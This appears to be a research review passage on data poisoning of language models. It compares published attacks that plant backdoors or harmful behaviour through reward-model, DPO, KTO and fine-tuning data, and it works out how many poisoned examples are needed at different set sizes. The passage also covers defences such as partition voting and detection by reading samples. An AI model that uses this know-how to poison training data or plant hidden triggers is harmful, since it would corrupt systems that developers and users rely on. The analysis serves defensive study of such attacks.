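Whether a large set of examples is harder to poison than a small one depends on what the unpoisoned examples teach and how the developer trains on the set. The table compares attacks on sets of very different sizes. A dash marks a missing count.

| Source and method | Set size | Dose | Share | Attacker's power | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
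| Liu and colleagues, few-shot prompt | 2 | 2 | 100% | Writes the prompt | Broad bad behavior | 41% of answers misaligned |
| Zhao and colleagues, few-shot prompt | 10–12 | 4–6 | 33–60% | Writes the prompt | Backdoor in film reviews | 94% success |
| He and colleagues, prompts drawn from a pool | – | – | 10% | Edits text | Lower accuracy | Down more than 7 points |
| Huang and colleagues, leaderboard | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | Deletes votes | New leader | Leader changed |
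| Wu and colleagues, reward model | 30,000 | about 90 | 0.3% | Flips labels | Promote one answer | 100% success |
| *RLHFPoison*, reward model and PPO | about 330,000 | about 16,500 | 5% | Flips labels | Longer answers | 73% of answers longer |
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model and PPO | about 42,500 | about 2,130 | 5% | Adds trigger, flips labels | Comply with harmful requests | Backdoor appeared |
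| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO | 42,537 | about 212 | 0.5% | Adds trigger, flips selected labels | Comply with harmful requests | Harmfulness 3.4 out of 5 |
| Hillel and colleagues, KTO | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | Rates answers | Insecure code | 60% of programs |
| Hillel and colleagues, KTO | 10,100 | 100 | 1% | Rates answers | False news | 73% of choices, up from 34% |
| Wan and colleagues, fine-tuning | about 5,000 | 100 | 2% | Writes demonstrations | Misread negative texts | 93% success |
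| Sun and colleagues, fine-tuning | 1,010 | 10 | 1% | Writes demonstrations | Planted content | 39% of poems |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | 1,000 | 50–90 | 5–9% | Writes demonstrations | Answers in German | Over 80% success |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | 100,000 | 50–90 | under 0.1% | Writes demonstrations | Answers in German | Over 80% success |
| Clarke and colleagues, fine-tuning | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100% | Writes demonstrations | Answers in German | 0% |
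| Clarke and colleagues, fine-tuning | 105,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | Writes demonstrations | Answers in German | 72% |

The rows differ in model, goal and training method as well as size, so a curve through them would mean little. Most of the studies also used a single set size, which makes their percentages easy to misread. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor appeared when they poisoned 5% of about 42,500 pairs. The same attack on a set of 500 pairs would take 25 poisoned pairs if the share matters, but about 2,130, more than four times the size of the set, if the number matters. Their main experiment can't show which matters, because the share and the number rise together in a set of fixed size.

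The same percentage of poisoned examples can also have different effects at different set sizes within a single experiment. Clarke and colleagues report that a given share of poisoned number lists could produce frequent German answers in a large set and no such answers in a small one.

### Clean examples that contradict the poison

An attacker has to poison more examples as the set grows if the new clean examples bear on the same question as the poison. If annotators prefer one answer to another by four to one, reversing the preference takes 2 flipped labels out of 5, but 1,501 out of 5,000. Adding labels on unrelated answers would barely change either number.

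This is probably also why *RLHFPoison*, whose goal involved nearly every pair, needed far more flips than Wu and colleagues' attack on a single answer.

Even in such cases, the share of labels an attacker must poison isn't quite constant, because a larger set gives the attacker more labels to choose from. Kusaka and colleagues reduced an attack from 5% of the labels to about 3.5% on their largest dataset, but got no reduction on their smallest.

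### Poison that nothing contradicts

A short calculation illustrates what happens when no clean example contains the poisoned feature. It is not a published result, but it balances the same forces as Nika and colleagues' analysis of a set with no clean data.

Suppose a reward model has a weight $w$ for a feature that appears only in the poisoned pairs, such as a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger. The feature adds $w$ to the score of the answer the attacker wants, and the two answers in each pair are otherwise equal. With $k$ poisoned pairs and a penalty on large weights, training minimizes

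$$-k\log\sigma(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

The slope of this loss is zero when

$$k\,\sigma(-w)=\lambda w$$

The clean pairs lack the feature, so they don't affect $w$, and the size of the set doesn't appear in the equation. The table gives the solutions for $\lambda=0.1$.

| Poisoned pairs | Fitted weight $w$ | Probability of preferring the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 2 | 2.13 | 89% |
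| 5 | 2.82 | 94% |
| 10 | 3.36 | 97% |

One pair has the same effect among five clean pairs as among five million. But a dose that doesn't grow with the set can still be large. To reach a probability $p$, the attacker needs

$$k=\frac{\lambda}{1-p}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

pairs, rounded up. That is 6 pairs for 95%, 46 for 99% and 691 for 99.9%, so the cost rises steeply with the strength of the preference the attacker wants.

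Some behaviors are also harder to teach than others. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to train an agent to take a hidden extra action in response to a trigger. The agent never learned to do this from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the set. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often took the action without the trigger, which made the attack easier to detect.

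Clean examples that do contain the feature change the result completely. If $m$ clean pairs have the trigger and the honest label, the balance becomes

$$k\,\sigma(-w)=\lambda w+m\,\sigma(w)$$

At $w=0$ the two sides are equal when $k=m$, so the attacker needs more than $m$ poisoned pairs to create any preference. If $m$ grows in proportion to the set, so does the number of poisoned pairs needed. Ordinary data may contain the pairs counted by $m$ if the trigger is a common word.

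### How averaging brings dilution back

The calculation adds up the loss over all the examples. If training instead minimizes the average loss over $N$ examples and keeps the penalty fixed, the balance becomes

$$\frac{k}{N}\,\sigma(-w)=\lambda w$$

and the share matters again. The next table compares the two versions for one poisoned pair, with $\lambda$ set to 0.1 for the sum and 0.02 for the average so that they agree for a set of five.

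| Set size | Probability, summed loss | Probability, averaged loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 84% |
| 50 | 84% | 60% |
| 500 | 84% | 51% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 50.1% |

Under the averaged loss, the attacker would need to poison 10 pairs in a set of 50 and 100 in a set of 500, or 20% of each set, to get back to 84%.

Developers rarely train language models to an exact minimum, so the closest practical counterpart is the length of training. If a developer goes through the set a fixed number of times, each poisoned example contributes to the same number of weight updates however large the set is, as with the summed loss. If the developer trains for a fixed number of steps, the model trains on each example less often as the set grows, and the poison weakens in proportion. Souly and colleagues went through each fine-tuning set once, which favors finding that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned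 examples. Their result might have been quite different if they had stopped every run after the same number of steps.

The researchers also tested whether a long history of clean training protects a model. They started from three checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and trained each on batches containing only poison. They used the same learning rate at every checkpoint to isolate the effect of the earlier clean data. The attack worked after about four batches whether the model had already seen 35,000 clean batches or 142,000.

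Two theoretical papers reach compatible conclusions for simpler models. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyze a classifier trained on an average loss, so a smaller share does weaken the attack. The attacker can compensate with a stronger trigger, meaning one that shifts the input further. If $\pi$ is the poisoned share and $\alpha$ is the strength needed for a given success rate, they find

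$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}\quad\text{for a linear model,}\qquad \alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}\quad\text{for a model that learns its own features}$$

If a set grows to 100 times its size with no added poison, the trigger must be 10 times as strong in the linear model but only about 3 times as strong in the model that learns features. In experiments on image classifiers, learning features also lowered the strength needed. This makes dilution a weaker defence for modern networks, but it doesn't fully explain why a constant dose of poison was enough for Souly and colleagues, who kept the trigger the same as their sets grew.

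Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that one example can be enough. The attacker doesn't need to see the clean data, only to know some general facts about it and about the training method. For a linear classifier trained on a summed loss, the poisoned example must have a length of at least

$$r>\frac12\left(n_c\tau R+\sqrt{n_c^2\tau^2R^2+\frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

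where $n_c$ is the number of clean examples, $R$ is the greatest length of any of them, and $C$ sets the weight of the training loss against the penalty. The number $\tau$ limits how closely the poison's direction matches that of any clean example. If there is no overlap, $\tau$ is zero and the requirement is $r>1/\sqrt{C}$ for a set of any size.

Even a slight overlap makes the set's size matter. With $R=C=1$ and $\tau=0.01$, the poison must be about 1.03 units long among 5 clean examples, 5.2 among 500 and 500 among 50,000. The last is 500 times as long as the longest clean example. In tests on real data, poison much shorter than the proof requires worked, but Peinemann and colleagues did not study detection. An attacker can't lengthen a word the way they can scale up a list of numbers, so the theorem doesn't show that one poisoned text can backdoor a language model.

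### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

All these results concern particular ways of training. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* asks how much poison the best possible defence could tolerate. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning method can get a particular input right with reasonable reliability. The conjecture is that, in a set of $N$ examples,

$$\text{tolerable poison}\;\le\;\Theta\!\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)$$

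where $\Theta$ means "of the order of" and leaves out a constant factor. With more poison than this, an attacker can reduce any learning method to guessing on that input. The attacker knows how clean data is distributed and can both insert and remove examples.

Suppose the correct answer differs between two possible worlds. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the data they produce, the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. A learner needs on the order of $1/\delta$ examples to tell the worlds apart. In a set of $N$ examples from one world, an attacker can make the data look exactly like data from the other by changing $\delta N$ examples on average. If $n$, the number of examples the learner needs, is about $1/\delta$, that is about $N/n$ changes.

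The paper proves the relationship for three simplified classification problems, and it remains a conjecture for others. In one of the three, a learner must memorize the labels of $m$ unrelated inputs. If a set of 50,000 examples covers 1,000 such inputs equally, each input appears about 50 times, so an attacker can corrupt the learned label of one input by changing roughly 50 examples.

It also predicts that learning methods that need fewer examples can support stronger defences. With better data augmentation, which creates varied copies of training images, the researchers' models needed about half as much data to reach the same accuracy on photographs, and partition voting could provably withstand roughly twice as many poisoned images.

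At first sight, a limit proportional to $N$ conflicts with Souly and colleagues' near-constant doses. Part of the answer is that $n$ can grow along with $N$. Suppose that only $r$ examples in the set bear on the question and that a learner needs $q$ of them. It then has to draw about $n=qN/r$ examples at random to find enough, so

$$\frac{N}{n}=\frac{r}{q}$$

Under the conjecture, the dose of poison a set can tolerate depends on how many relevant clean examples it contains. This gives no reason to expect the harmless exchanges in Souly and colleagues' harmful-request test to protect the model. The comparison is loose, though, because the model could already refuse harmful requests before fine-tuning.

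That doesn't explain the German test, in which every clean example paired a question with an English answer. The limit should have risen about a hundredfold from the smallest set to the largest, but 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for both. This result is still compatible with the conjecture, because the conjecture describes the best defence and Souly and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning.

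A developer could split the 100,000 examples into 1,000 parts of 100, train a model on each part, and have the models vote on each answer. Ninety poisoned examples would reach at most 90 of the models, so they couldn't overturn a lead of more than 180 votes. With only 1,000 examples, parts of the same size would give ten models, and 90 poisoned examples could easily reach all of them. The larger set contains enough clean data to resist the attack, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use it that way. To use voting, the developer has to run up to 1,000 models or train a new one on their combined answers.

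### Damage to general quality

A share is the natural measure when poison makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of their pretraining text was corrupt. They then compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on clean data. The relative increase followed an approximate power law,

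$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and the exponent $a$ was not a whole number.

The low value of $a$ was unexpected. If the training objective changes smoothly with the poisoned share and the clean model is already at its optimum, $a$ should be 2, and doubling the share should quadruple the damage. Halder and colleagues explain lower exponents with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. In that model, with one setting for how common these examples are, doubling the share multiplies the damage by about 1.6 when data is scarce relative to the number of features and by about 2.8 when it is plentiful. In the language models, the exponent also drifted during training and varied with model size.

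Halder and colleagues state that they don't measure attack success. Their law can't predict it either, because a backdoor can work almost every time while leaving perplexity on clean text unchanged. So the law isn't evidence for or against the claim that backdoors need a near-constant dose.

### Sets of 5, 50 and 500

Few experiments have tested poisoning on sets as small as those developers use to specify one person's tastes or one company's policy. The next table lists exact results of the Bradley–Terry formula separately from researchers' measurements. The second column assumes that honest labels on a single question split four to one.

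| Set size | Flips needed to reverse the preference | Nearest measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 (40%) | Few-shot prompts of 2 to 12 demonstrations |
| 50 | 16 (32%) | Prompts of 64 demonstrations, all harmful |
| 500 | 151 (30%) | Fine-tuning sets of about 1,000 |

The best evidence for sets of five examples comes from prompts. He and colleagues' results suggest that altering one demonstration in five lowered accuracy on one classification task by about 17 points on average. That estimate does not measure a change in values. None of the studies covered here fine-tuned a model on five examples with one of them poisoned.

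Souly and colleagues' fitted equation isn't useful for sets this small. By that equation, an attacker would need about 30 poisoned examples for 80% success in a set of 500 and about 21 in a set of five, which is impossible. The equation was also fitted to runs in which the model saw each example only once.

Developers usually train on each example many more times when the set is tiny. DITTO can use a single demonstration in forty comparisons, and it would repeat a poisoned one just as often. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data before it learns the behavior. If so, repeating one example could partly make up for having few poisoned examples. This is an extrapolation, though. Forty copies of one example lack the variety of forty different ones, so a trigger learned from one text might not work in others.

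A set of 500 examples is close enough in size to those tested to allow a rough estimate of how many an attacker must poison. With about 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues needed between 20 and 90 poisoned ones, depending on the learning rate. With only 10 poisoned examples, Sun and colleagues planted content in 39% of poems on average in their main tests, but in less than 5% when they trained all of a model's weights. An attacker who can write demonstrations for a set of 500 might therefore need to poison 10 to 90 of them, or 2% to 18% of the set. The developer's training method accounts for much of that range.

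Fifty examples is the hardest size to judge. The numbers of poisoned examples measured on larger sets would make up anywhere from a fifth of a fifty-example set to more than all of it, and the results from short prompts involve no training. It is reasonable to assume that a few poisoned examples can matter, but no experiment here supports a particular number.

### Access, detection and computing

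An attacker needs access to the set as well as enough poisoned examples. A small set may have only one author. If that person wrote five labels, changing two of them could require breaking into their account or deceiving them. A large set often has many contributors whom the developer barely knows. Souly and colleagues point out that larger sets are easier to poison because they offer more opportunities to insert examples, while the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant.

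Attacks that must poison a constant share of the data don't get easier in this way. *RLHFPoison* flips 16,500 labels, as many as three or four of PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators produced in total. The method picks these labels from the whole dataset, so the attacker would also need to change other people's labels.

The risk of detection also changes with the size of the set. Suppose a developer reads 50 examples and recognizes a poisoned one 20% of the time. If the set has 50 examples and two are poisoned, the developer has a 36% chance of noticing at least one. With 50 poisoned examples, the chance is 64% in a set of 500 and 0.5% in a set of 100,000. Checking every example in the largest set would take 2,000 times as much reading as in the smallest.

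Attackers can sometimes use computing power and inside knowledge to reduce the amount of data they must poison, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did by selecting which pairs to poison. Other searches need little computing power. Huang and colleagues checked about 50,000 leaderboard votes for influential ones in under three minutes on a personal computer, and a developer can run the same check to find the votes most worth reviewing. If a few-shot prompt has five demonstrations, an attacker could try altering each one to see which change works best.
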